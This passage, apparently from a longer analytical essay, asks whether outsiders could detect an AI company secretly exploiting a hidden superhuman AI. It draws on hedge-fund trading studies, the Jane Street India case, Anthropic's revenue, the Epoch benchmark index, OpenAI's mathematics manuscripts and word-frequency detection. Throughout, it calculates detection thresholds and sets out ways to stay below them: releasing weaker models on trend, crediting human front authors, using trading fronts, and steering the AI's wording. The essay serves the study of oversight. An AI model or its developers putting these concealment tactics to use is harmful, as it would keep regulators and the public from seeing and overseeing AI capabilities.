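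Removing the investors makes sense if Kyle's limit applies, because when market noise caps the total profit, extra money from outsiders adds little to it and gives more people a claim on it. Medallion is also the best precedent for a company that hopes to trade on a secret. People have known for decades that the fund has an edge and who owns it, but outsiders have not worked out its method. However, observers can attribute its success to brilliant mathematicians with good computers, without supposing a hidden superhuman AI. A secretive AI company with a trading desk could offer the same explanation.

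Most trading advantages are less durable. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who used the strategy descriptions of 7,896 US hedge funds to identify those that use AI to predict prices and generate trading signals. Before 2017, these funds beat other funds by about half a percentage point a month. Afterwards the researchers could not distinguish the difference from zero, and early adopters lost their lead too.

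AI-driven funds also outperformed other funds run by the same adviser by about 35 basis points a month, which suggests the gain came from the AI strategies and not just from better-managed firms. The AI-driven funds did not all make the same trades. The average correlation between their returns was only 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds. So their advantage seems to have faded without the funds taking identical positions, though they may still have been competing for the same kinds of opportunity.

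Any rival could adopt the techniques these funds used, but none would have the hidden AI, so its edge should last longer, until rivals build something comparable. The study also covers only funds whose descriptions mention AI, and a fund with an especially valuable method has good reason not to mention it.

A gain of this size would be hard to detect in a single fund. If a fund's monthly return typically differs from its peers' by 2 percentage points, a lead of half a point a month would take 144 months, or 12 years, to reach a z-score of 3. Chen, Sialm and Xu could detect the gain because they pooled many funds that had disclosed their use of AI.

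The profits would also be modest for a company with a superhuman AI. AI-driven funds held about $12 billion in 2024. If they had kept their earlier lead on all of that money, the lead would have earned them about $720 million a year. At that rate, it would take about 14 years to earn $10 billion, the low end of the range used in the forum essay on secret intelligence explosions. To earn that much sooner, the company would have to trade much more money or predict much better, and either would make it easier to notice.

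Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds adopting generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, earned abnormal returns (the part not explained by known risks) 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than those that did not. That is 17 to 33 basis points a month, a smaller lead than the earlier AI funds had. Large, older and more active hedge funds benefited, but small and young ones did not, nor did other kinds of investment companies. Funds that had hired people with AI skills before ChatGPT came out did especially well.

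The two studies are compatible. Many of the funds in the first used AI to trade liquid instruments on broad economic trends, while most of the gain in the second came from using a new tool to analyse individual companies. If the earlier pattern repeats, the new gain will shrink as more funds adopt such tools. Sheng and colleagues estimated that 21% of hedge funds had adopted generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60% by 2024.

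The researchers' method matters as much here as their result, because they inferred which funds were using AI from the funds' trades. Large US investment managers have to disclose many of their shareholdings every quarter. The researchers had ChatGPT analyse companies' conference calls with investors, then measured how much better they could explain each fund's trades by adding ChatGPT's answers to ordinary financial figures. If the answers helped a lot, the fund had probably been using something like ChatGPT. The estimated false-positive rate was about 2%, and a survey of fund managers gave similar adoption figures.

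Outsiders have already inferred funds' use of AI from public records of trades. They could do this because they had the same AI as the funds. They would not have access to a company's hidden superhuman AI, so they could not get its assessment of a conference call to compare with the company's trades. Quarterly disclosures would also miss any position the company opened and closed within the quarter.

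Sheng and colleagues also found that hedge funds' use of generative AI affected the whole market, making prices more efficient but at first widening the information gap between the funds and other investors. Kyle's model predicts roughly this when some traders become better informed. Someone studying the whole market might see a similar change after a company started trading with a hidden AI, but today they would probably attribute it to the AI that everyone already knows about.

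Ordinary AI may already be good enough to make that explanation convincing. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a language model search the web every trading day from April 2025 to January 2026 and score the roughly 1,000 largest US public companies as investments, using only information available at the time. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks returned about 50%, compared with 26% for all the companies. After allowing for known risks, the excess return was 18.4 basis points a day, or about 46% a year. The model showed no skill at picking losers, and its advantage shrank quickly beyond the top 20.

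This preliminary paper covers nine good months for the stock market, and its returns are calculated rather than earned by real trading. A fund that put billions into 20 stocks every morning would push up the prices it paid. The statistical result is still revealing. An edge of 46% a year, which almost any fund manager would envy, had a t-statistic of only 2.46. A t-statistic works much like a z-score, so the edge was still short of 3 and would have needed about 13 months at the same rate to reach it. A company could make a lot of money before its record looked better than luck, and by then it could plausibly say that it had been using an AI anyone can buy.

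### How Jane Street's Indian trades came to light

Jane Street, an American trading firm, made $4.3 billion in India in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025). There is no suggestion that it had a superhuman AI, but its strategy was secret, and how outsiders came to examine that strategy and the profits is unusually well documented.

Jane Street set off the inquiry by suing Millennium Management, a hedge fund it accused of using its proprietary trading strategies without permission. In April 2024, press reports on the case revealed that the secret strategy concerned India. Those reports led the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, to look into the firm's trades, according to SEBI's interim order of July 2025, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

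SEBI's allegations concern the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks, and options on it, which are contracts whose value depends on the index's level when they expire. SEBI alleged that on certain expiry days Jane Street bought large amounts of the underlying stocks and futures, which held the index up, while it built much larger positions in options that would gain if the index fell. It could afford to lose money on the stocks because the options market was so much bigger. On 17 January 2024, SEBI's main example, options trading was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the underlying shares.

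SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the market and ordered the firm to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, about $570 million, in what it called unlawful gains. That was about 13% of the firm's total profit in India between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI used unusually profitable days to decide which trades to examine, but said that "trading profits by themselves are certainly not an indication of any illegality".

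Moneylife's *Jane Street Accused of Massively Rigging India's Derivatives Market* (2025) reported that Jane Street immediately disputed the findings. The firm denied manipulation again before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Under the terms set out in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025), the trading ban lapsed once the firm had put the money in escrow. But in September 2025, Republic Business' *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025) cited a Reuters report that Jane Street was still choosing not to trade in India.

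The firm mainly argues that others have already cleared it. Its lawyers point to a review by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and another by SEBI's own surveillance department the next month. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street 'manipulation' case on 21 October*, both found no proof that the firm's trades had influenced the index to benefit its options. SEBI then set up a new team, which reached the opposite conclusion. The earlier reviews covered only 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's interim order, so much of the evidence was the same, but not all of it.

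Jane Street appealed to the tribunal to obtain these reviews and other records. On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its order on that request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. The order will decide access to the documents, not whether Jane Street manipulated the market. SEBI had said its own investigation was still under way.

The case gives mixed support to the argument that using a secret reveals it. Jane Street's profits were enormous and the exchange had a record of every trade, yet SEBI said its inquiry began with newspaper stories about a lawsuit. The firm had drawn attention to its strategy by suing to stop others from using it. Without the lawsuit, the trades might have continued for longer, although SEBI also said in its order that by December 2024 it had seen odd price swings on expiry days and a few traders taking by far the largest risks.

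The attention did not stop the profits quickly either. Press reports named India in April 2024, and SEBI acted 15 months later. In the financial year between those events, Jane Street's Indian business increased its trading gains almost six-fold, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026).

A competitor may also have helped prompt SEBI to look again at trades that two reviews had passed. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, Jane Street's lawyer told the tribunal that the firm believes a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates complained to SEBI and met one of its senior officials, and that this led to the new inquiry. But this is one side's account, and it doesn't show that the fund had worked out Jane Street's strategy from its own losses.

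### Who can see the trades

Kyle's model assumes that nobody can tell who placed which order, but in real markets some people can, and how much they see depends on their role.

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Rival traders and market makers | Their own results, and market prices | Who is behind most of the orders |
| A broker | Its client's name and the orders it handles | What the client does through other brokers |
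| An exchange | Orders and trades on its own market, account by account | Trades elsewhere, and hidden links between accounts |
| A regulator | The exchanges' records, and traders' answers to its questions | Much of what happens in other countries |
| The public | Prices, volumes and some large investors' quarterly holdings | Which investor made which trade |

In the Indian case, account records let SEBI add up the results of separate Jane Street companies. SEBI used data from the exchange to list each company's profits and losses by type of product. It first linked the companies because they had given the same web domain, janestreet.com, when they opened their trading accounts, and company filings confirmed the link. A company trading on a hidden AI would be foolish to leave such an obvious link, but to avoid one it would need fronts that could pass a broker's identity checks. The public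 sees far less than SEBI did, and even Jane Street has had to ask the tribunal for details of the counterparties to its own trades. SEBI's lawyers have refused, saying the information is irrelevant to the allegations.

Investigators can pursue quite small sums when they have a reason to look up an account. US prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, made more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the indictment alleges that Van Dyke opened an account at the betting site Polymarket on 26 December 2025 and bought shares that would pay out if particular events happened in Venezuela. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January. In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the charges, clearing the way for a trial.

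The prosecutors could compare Van Dyke's bets with a secret he had signed an agreement to keep. If a company's AI made equally good predictions from public information, investigators would have no such secret to find. The exchange's records might name the company from the first day, but trading on one's own analysis of public information is generally legal, so a regulator who noticed the profits might see no reason to open a case.

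## Revenue and product releases

An AI company can profit from a hidden AI by using it to improve the products it already sells, without having to trade. Outsiders would notice only if its revenue grew much faster than they expected, and they already expect AI companies to grow fast.

Anthropic is the most useful example because it recently had to publish its accounts. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It made $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

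### How much growth would look strange

Fast-growing companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription fees.

The sources for Anthropic's run-rate figures vary in how official they are. The company itself announced the figures for December and April, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). The March figure came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Small (2026) repeated it, along with a figure for a few weeks earlier, in *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion*. Fortune (2026) gave the figure for May. The last two figures come from Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange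 Commission (SEC).

| Date | Run rate | Per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $25 million | Company statement |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $38 million | Press report |
| Early March | Over $19 billion | $52 million | Unnamed sources |
| April | Over $30 billion | $82 million | Company statement |
| May | $47 billion | $129 million | Press report |
| 30 September | $71 billion | $195 million | Worked out from the filing |
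| 31 October | $81 billion | $222 million | Filing |

The Omegas' media company, which some outsiders suspected of having strong AI, took in $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate passed that level in the spring of 2026. It rose by about $28 billion between early March and the end of May, three-quarters of what the Omegas' company added in a similar time.

Anyone can pay for Claude, try it and understand why other people pay for it, so any extra sales that came from a hidden AI would look like ordinary sales. Suppose the AI accounted for a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.7 billion. Revenue grew by 47% that quarter and would have grown by 32% without the AI. Either figure would have looked like a slowdown, because revenue had more than doubled the quarter before.

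Even Anthropic's managers, who know what models they have, did not predict its growth well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned its capacity for growth of ten times a year. Revenue triples in a quarter at the first rate and grows by 78% at the second. Starting from $9 billion, the plan implied a run rate of about $16 billion by the end of March, but Amodei's figure implies about $27 billion. The plan's implied run rate was thus about $11 billion too low after three months, and outsiders are unlikely to have a better baseline.

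The earlier detection test gives a rough idea of how much extra revenue a company like this could hide. The run rates in the table imply average growth of about 49% a month from January to March, 25% in April and May, 11% from June to September and 14% in October. The standard deviation of monthly growth over those ten months is about 17 percentage points. An observer with one new month of data would miss excess growth of up to three standard deviations, or 51 points. On a run rate of $81 billion, that is $41 billion a year, more than the Omegas' media company took in in total.

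That calculation overstates the limit, because much of the variation is a gradual slowdown that a careful observer would allow for. Even if monthly growth varied by only 5 points, as in the earlier example, the limit would still be $12 billion a year.

October 2026 was a small real-world test. Anthropic's growth had slowed and investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, presumably for the run rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic then added $10 billion in a month and passed that figure two months before the end of the year. Ehsan pointed out that one strong month quickly raises a figure based on 28 days, and a Reuters story, carried in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, attributed the company's growth to demand for Claude, especially its coding agent.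 These ordinary explanations are probably right, but they would have seemed just as plausible if a hidden AI had helped.

### What the accounts reveal

Anthropic had no public accounts until 26 October 2026, when it published the document a company must file before selling shares on a US stock market. Until then, it could choose which figures to announce, but outsiders still knew a lot about its revenue. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which compiled what was already on record, gave reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gave a projection of $10.9 billion for the second. The accounts later showed about $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion.

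*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* notes that the filing confirmed a series of Reuters exclusives, so somebody had clearly been passing on accurate information. Business partners can also reveal information about a company. Augment mentions a reported contract, disclosed in a SpaceX filing, under which Anthropic pays Elon Musk's xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

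OpenAI is still private, and estimates of its revenue are much further apart. PYMNTS put its run rate near $50 billion in October, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. A hidden AI could earn $20 billion a year without pushing OpenAI's revenue outside the range of published estimates.

A stock-market listing slowly replaces some of this guesswork with official figures. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, as Anthropic (2026) announced. It could keep the draft private until 15 days before it began presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The first public version had blanks where investors expected third-quarter revenue and a table of contractual obligations. Anthropic filled in most of them a week later, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), and gave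 the October run rate on 10 November. The shares began trading on 19 November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish results every quarter.

No outside party has verified the official run rate. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) argued that Anthropic's gross accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of some competitors. When a customer buys an AI model through a reseller, gross accounting counts the full price, while net accounting leaves out the reseller's share.

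The larger problem is that accounts show how much money came in but not why. Costs are a better clue than sales, because a hidden AI that made Claude cheaper to run would raise profit margins. But the company could spend the savings on research, and its profits already vary a lot. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

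The accounts do make some deceptions harder. A company would have to invent customers and fool its auditors to pass off secret trading profits as sales of Claude. Buyers of newly listed shares can also sue if the prospectus is misleading because it leaves out an important fact, and having a superhuman AI would surely count as one. A vague warning may give the company some protection, though. Anthropic told investors that its growing use of AI in its own research might make its models advance faster than its safety work, which a company could honestly say whether or not it had a superhuman AI.

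Secrecy is also expensive for a company that sells shares. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each. If it had been hiding an AI that would have doubled the price, buyers would have paid $81 billion for shares worth about $163 billion, at the expense of the earlier owners. A company with a secret that valuable would do better to delay its listing or borrow.

### Turning a capability into sales

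Anthropic could turn better models into revenue quickly because it already had the rest of a business. The economist David Teece used the term complementary assets for the other things an innovator needs, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. In 1986 he gave the example of EMI, a British company best known for its records, which invented the CT scanner. Hospitals needed training and maintenance that EMI was poorly placed to provide, and within a decade it had lost the business to competitors such as General Electric. A company that used a superhuman AI to design a better scanner would still need those assets. If another company owned them, that company would want a share of the profits and would need to examine the product closely.

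Another economist, Kenneth Arrow, described a second obstacle in 1962. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Anthropic avoids this by selling Claude's answers, which customers can sample without getting the model itself. It calls this "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express. A company can't sell a hidden AI's intelligence this way without revealing it. It has to sell something the AI has made or improved, and how soon that brings in money depends on the product.

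**Software** can bring in revenue fastest. A company that charges by usage can start earning from an update the day it releases it. Almost nobody outside the company has to see the product first, apart from large customers whose security staff want to check it. If the product runs on the company's own computers, customers never see the code. The customer base is the complementary asset that takes longest to build. According to Ehsan, the number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year grew from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. A start-up with an equally good product but no customers would have to build that base from scratch.

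**A drug** is the slowest product to release. The AI might find the right molecule in an afternoon, but trials would still have to wait for patients to recover, and it usually takes about ten years to turn a promising molecule into a product on sale. In the US, the company has to send its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days before it can test the drug on people. Those tests involve doctors, ethics committees and hundreds or thousands of volunteers. The company could get paid sooner by selling the rights to a large drug maker, but the buyer's chemists would first want to know exactly what they were buying.

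A run of successful drugs would also stand out. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so a new company would have roughly a one-in-1,000 chance of getting its first three approved by luck, which is a z-score of just over 3. By then the company might have been at work for ten years, giving people plenty of time to ask how it chose its molecules.

**A film** falls somewhere in between. An AI that could generate a whole film might finish it in days, but a cinema chain or streaming service would want to watch it before paying. Arrow's paradox is weaker here, because copyright stops a buyer who has seen a film from using it without permission. However, US courts have held that a work made entirely by a machine can't have copyright. To protect the film, the company would have to credit human authors, who would need to keep quiet. The money would arrive within weeks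 or months of release, and millions of viewers could notice anything strange. A company that streamed its own films, as the Omegas did with their series, could at least avoid dealing with buyers.

An AI company can earn money soonest from a hidden AI by improving the software it already sells, and those improvements would also surprise people least. A string of new medicines would surprise people much more and would bring in little money for years.

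### How large a leap would be unprecedented

Customers and rivals can test a product, so a release that was too good might expose the company even if its revenue did not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to judge whether a release is suspiciously good. Epoch says the index uses at least four test scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen tests. Because models haven't all been given the same tests, and a test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, Epoch puts all the scores on one scale, much as chess ratings make it possible to compare players who have never played each other.

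The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, or 15 by some estimates.

From the start of 2024 to 1 September 2026, 17 models set a new record in Epoch's data. The median improvement on the previous record was 2 points. These were the five largest, converted into time at 14 points a year:

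| Model | Released | Score | Gain on previous record | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 points | 5.7 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 points | 5.2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 points | 2.7 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 points | 2.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 points | 2.1 months |

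OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on the same day. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The o1-preview model scored 5.8 points above the old record. Models without this ability had been improving by about 6 points a year, and at that rate the jump to o1-mini would have taken 13 months.

That was a real anomaly, but OpenAI explained it by announcing the new kind of model. The explanation became more credible in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored 3 points more than o1-mini. A company with a hidden superhuman AI could also credit a leap to a new method, perhaps one the AI had invented. But the explanation would become less believable if competitors tried the method and got much smaller gains.

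It also took a while to measure the change in pace. Epoch AI's report on the acceleration came out in April 2026, 19 months after o1-mini. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If researchers with public data can disagree by five months about when a whole industry sped up, they would struggle to date a secret speedup at one company.

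A gain of more than 6.6 points would be the largest since the start of 2024, but it might only reflect error in the index. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5, the last model in the data to set a record, a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is about as wide as o1-mini's gain. Scores also change when Epoch re-estimates them. An earlier edition had Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 by 2 points, and the later one has GPT-5.2 slightly ahead.

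If the scores of two recent record-setting models have independent errors of about this size, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. A new model would then have to beat the old record by 8 points, or seven months of progress, to reach a z-score of 3. The true threshold is probably lower, because the models share many tests, so their errors partly cancel.

A model can also look too good for its release date. For a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026, the score predicted by the trend is 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. One such model in 20 would exceed the upper limit by chance. If scores above the trend follow a bell curve, a z-score of 3 would require a score of about 180, which is nearly ten months ahead of the trend.

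The company can stay below all these limits by keeping its best model off the market, since Epoch can only score models that someone has tested. Suppose the hidden AI would score 200 on the day the trend reaches 169. The company could use it to build weaker models and release them exactly on trend for more than two years before the public frontier reached 200. Outsiders would see a successful company that often set records. But the company would be selling only a small part of what its AI could do, and it could continue only while its rivals stayed behind. The typical record-holder on this index has lost the lead after about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

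## Scientific papers and patents

A company that keeps its best model off the market can still publish what the model discovers. Outsiders might then suspect that an AI was involved from the number of discoveries, their quality or the way the papers are written. They might also become suspicious if the company's scientists stopped publishing. Patents differ from papers because the law determines what a company must reveal and when.

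### The mathematics that OpenAI released

The clearest example of research by an unreleased model is in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) claimed to settle whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

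Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if all 4,000 attempts had cost $1,000 each, the total would be $4 million, which a large AI company could easily spend without anyone noticing.

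OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one had undermined the other two, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and the company corrected 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share at about a third. Mathematicians have to check the others by reading them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

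A Lean proof guarantees only the statement in the code, so somebody still has to check that it matches the original problem. Nobody had done that for the October results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example in which the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the written one. The Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved, and its rules require a long review, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

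Outsiders know even less about how the model works. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It did not publish most of the prompts, and Sutherland said people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. People can therefore check that a proof is correct but can't confirm what produced it.

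### The same papers under human names

Suppose OpenAI had not mentioned its model and had released the 722 manuscripts gradually over two years under the names of human mathematicians.

The number of papers alone would not have exposed the company. If mathematicians publish 40,000 papers a year, another 361 would raise the total by less than 1%. The importance of the results would have been harder to hide. Leech and colleagues count 90 solutions to problems on a list of the 500 most important open ones, as ranked by AI systems. Suppose mathematicians would normally solve an average of ten of those 500 a year, and that the solutions are independent random events. The expected number in two years is then 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 90 extra solutions would put the total about 20 standard deviations above the expected number.

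To stay below a z-score of 3, the company could release only 13 of the 90 in those two years. The limit grows with the square root of time, so the company would need 90 years to release them all. It would do better to publish the minor results and keep most of the major ones to itself.

However, this test covers the whole field, so a high z-score would show that somebody had found a much better way of doing mathematics, but not who. Mathematicians would have suspected AI early, since some told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had suddenly become prominent in the previous six months. But they might have assumed that the authors were using models anyone can buy.

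Even a very famous result can plausibly have a human author. Hours after Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced his Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, a Stanford mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft without AI. Mathematicians were still working through the draft when Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* appeared. They did not dismiss it on the grounds that the problem was too hard for a person.

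Someone who passed off an AI's proof as their own would have trouble explaining it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". He could admit this because he had credited Claude. Someone who claimed sole credit would have to answer questions about the proof at seminars for months.

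The company would also need many people to pose as authors. If each took credit for solving three of the 372 problems, it would need 124 people, and all of them would know that they had not written the papers published under their names. If they all worked for the company, outsiders could easily add up their results. If they worked at universities, the company would have to recruit them and trust them to keep quiet.

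The choice of problems was another clue. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. These mathematicians suggested that the model was posing its own problems. But they already knew that an AI had written the papers, and they would probably have seen an odd question from a human author as original.

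Mathematicians would probably have suspected heavy use of AI if the full set had been released over two years. They would have needed a leak or a link between the authors to trace the results to one company's unreleased model. A company that published only two or three of the major results a year would have run little risk of raising suspicion or being identified.

### A cipher that was better than anyone could see

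Experts can recognise an important theorem as soon as they know it is correct, but other kinds of work contain knowledge that nobody can recognise until they have it themselves. The best-known example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s with advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The US government published the design in 1975 and adopted it as a standard in 1977.

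DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. Anyone could read the tables, but the designers would not fully explain how they had chosen the numbers. In 1976 a Stanford group that included Martin Hellman found suspicious patterns in them. Critics feared that the NSA had planted a secret weakness.

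Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, and these give clues to the key. The method broke the Japanese cipher FEAL-8 with a few thousand messages. The best version of the attack on DES, published in 1992, needed 2⁴⁷ messages, or about 140 trillion. They also found that small changes to the S-boxes made DES much weaker, so these tables seemed designed to resist an attack that academics had only just discovered.

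Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, confirmed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. One of their rules was that changing one input bit of an S-box must change at least two output bits. After talking to the NSA, they kept their rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack. Other countries could then have used it against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage.

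The evidence was therefore public for about 15 years before any outsider could interpret it. People noticed something odd about the S-boxes, but what they concluded was nearly the opposite of the truth. Even in 1990, outsiders could recognise only what they had just discovered themselves. In 1993 the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another attack that worked somewhat better on DES than Biham and Shamir's, which suggests that the designers had not prepared for it.

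A hidden AI's work could be similarly hard to recognise if its main advantage was avoiding a problem nobody else knew about. A chip might resist a kind of failure that engineers had never seen, or a trading system might avoid a risk that rival firms had not discovered. Customers would see an ordinary product with some unexplained design choices.

Weaker AI would not necessarily help outsiders judge such work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Monash University professor Melissa Lee wrote that she had asked the public model GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts, and its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That answer may have been right, but if the result is correct, a model a step behind the hidden one misclassified a real discovery.

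How long the secret lasts depends on how far behind outsiders are. Academic cryptographers were about 16 years behind IBM. Rival AI companies have recently been months apart, so they might soon understand what a competitor's AI had done, unless that AI was improving faster than theirs.

### Telltale words

The wording of a paper can reveal the use of AI even when its ideas do not. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) measured how scientists' writing changed after ChatGPT came out. They analysed more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

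The study compared the share of 2024 abstracts that contained each word with the share expected from the trend before ChatGPT. The word "delves" appeared about 28 times as often as expected. Words that were unusually common in earlier years mostly reflected new subjects, such as the coronavirus, but in 2024 most of them were matters of style.

They then took a set of these words and measured how many more abstracts than expected contained at least one of them. From this gap, they estimated that authors had used a large language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts in 2024, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers. Both figures are minimums, because they miss AI-assisted abstracts that contain none of the words.

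The method is much better at measuring AI use across a population than at identifying one author who used it. Suppose a word appears in one in 1,000 abstracts written without AI and one in 50 written with it. If 13.5% of a million abstracts are AI-assisted, about 3,565 will contain the word, compared with 1,000 if nobody had used AI, which is a z-score of about 81. But if one author used AI for five abstracts, there would be a 90% chance that none of them contained the word. And about a quarter of the abstracts that did contain it would have been written without AI.

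Kobak's method doesn't require a sample of the AI's writing, so in principle it could detect a hidden model with its own writing habits. Suppose the company's 722 papers all appeared in one year, and the AI's new favourite word appeared in them at the same rate of one paper in 50. About 14 of them would contain the word, when less than one normally would. That would look very suspicious to anyone who knew which papers belonged together. But someone searching all 40,000 of the year's papers would expect about 40 to contain the word by chance, so 14 more would give a z-score of only 2.2. Several such words would give a stronger signal, but the company could also tell the AI to avoid them.

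The October manuscripts were easier to recognise than that. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, had already told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper was "not written for humans". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October texts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague of Lee's said that as a journal editor he would have thrown one straight in the bin.

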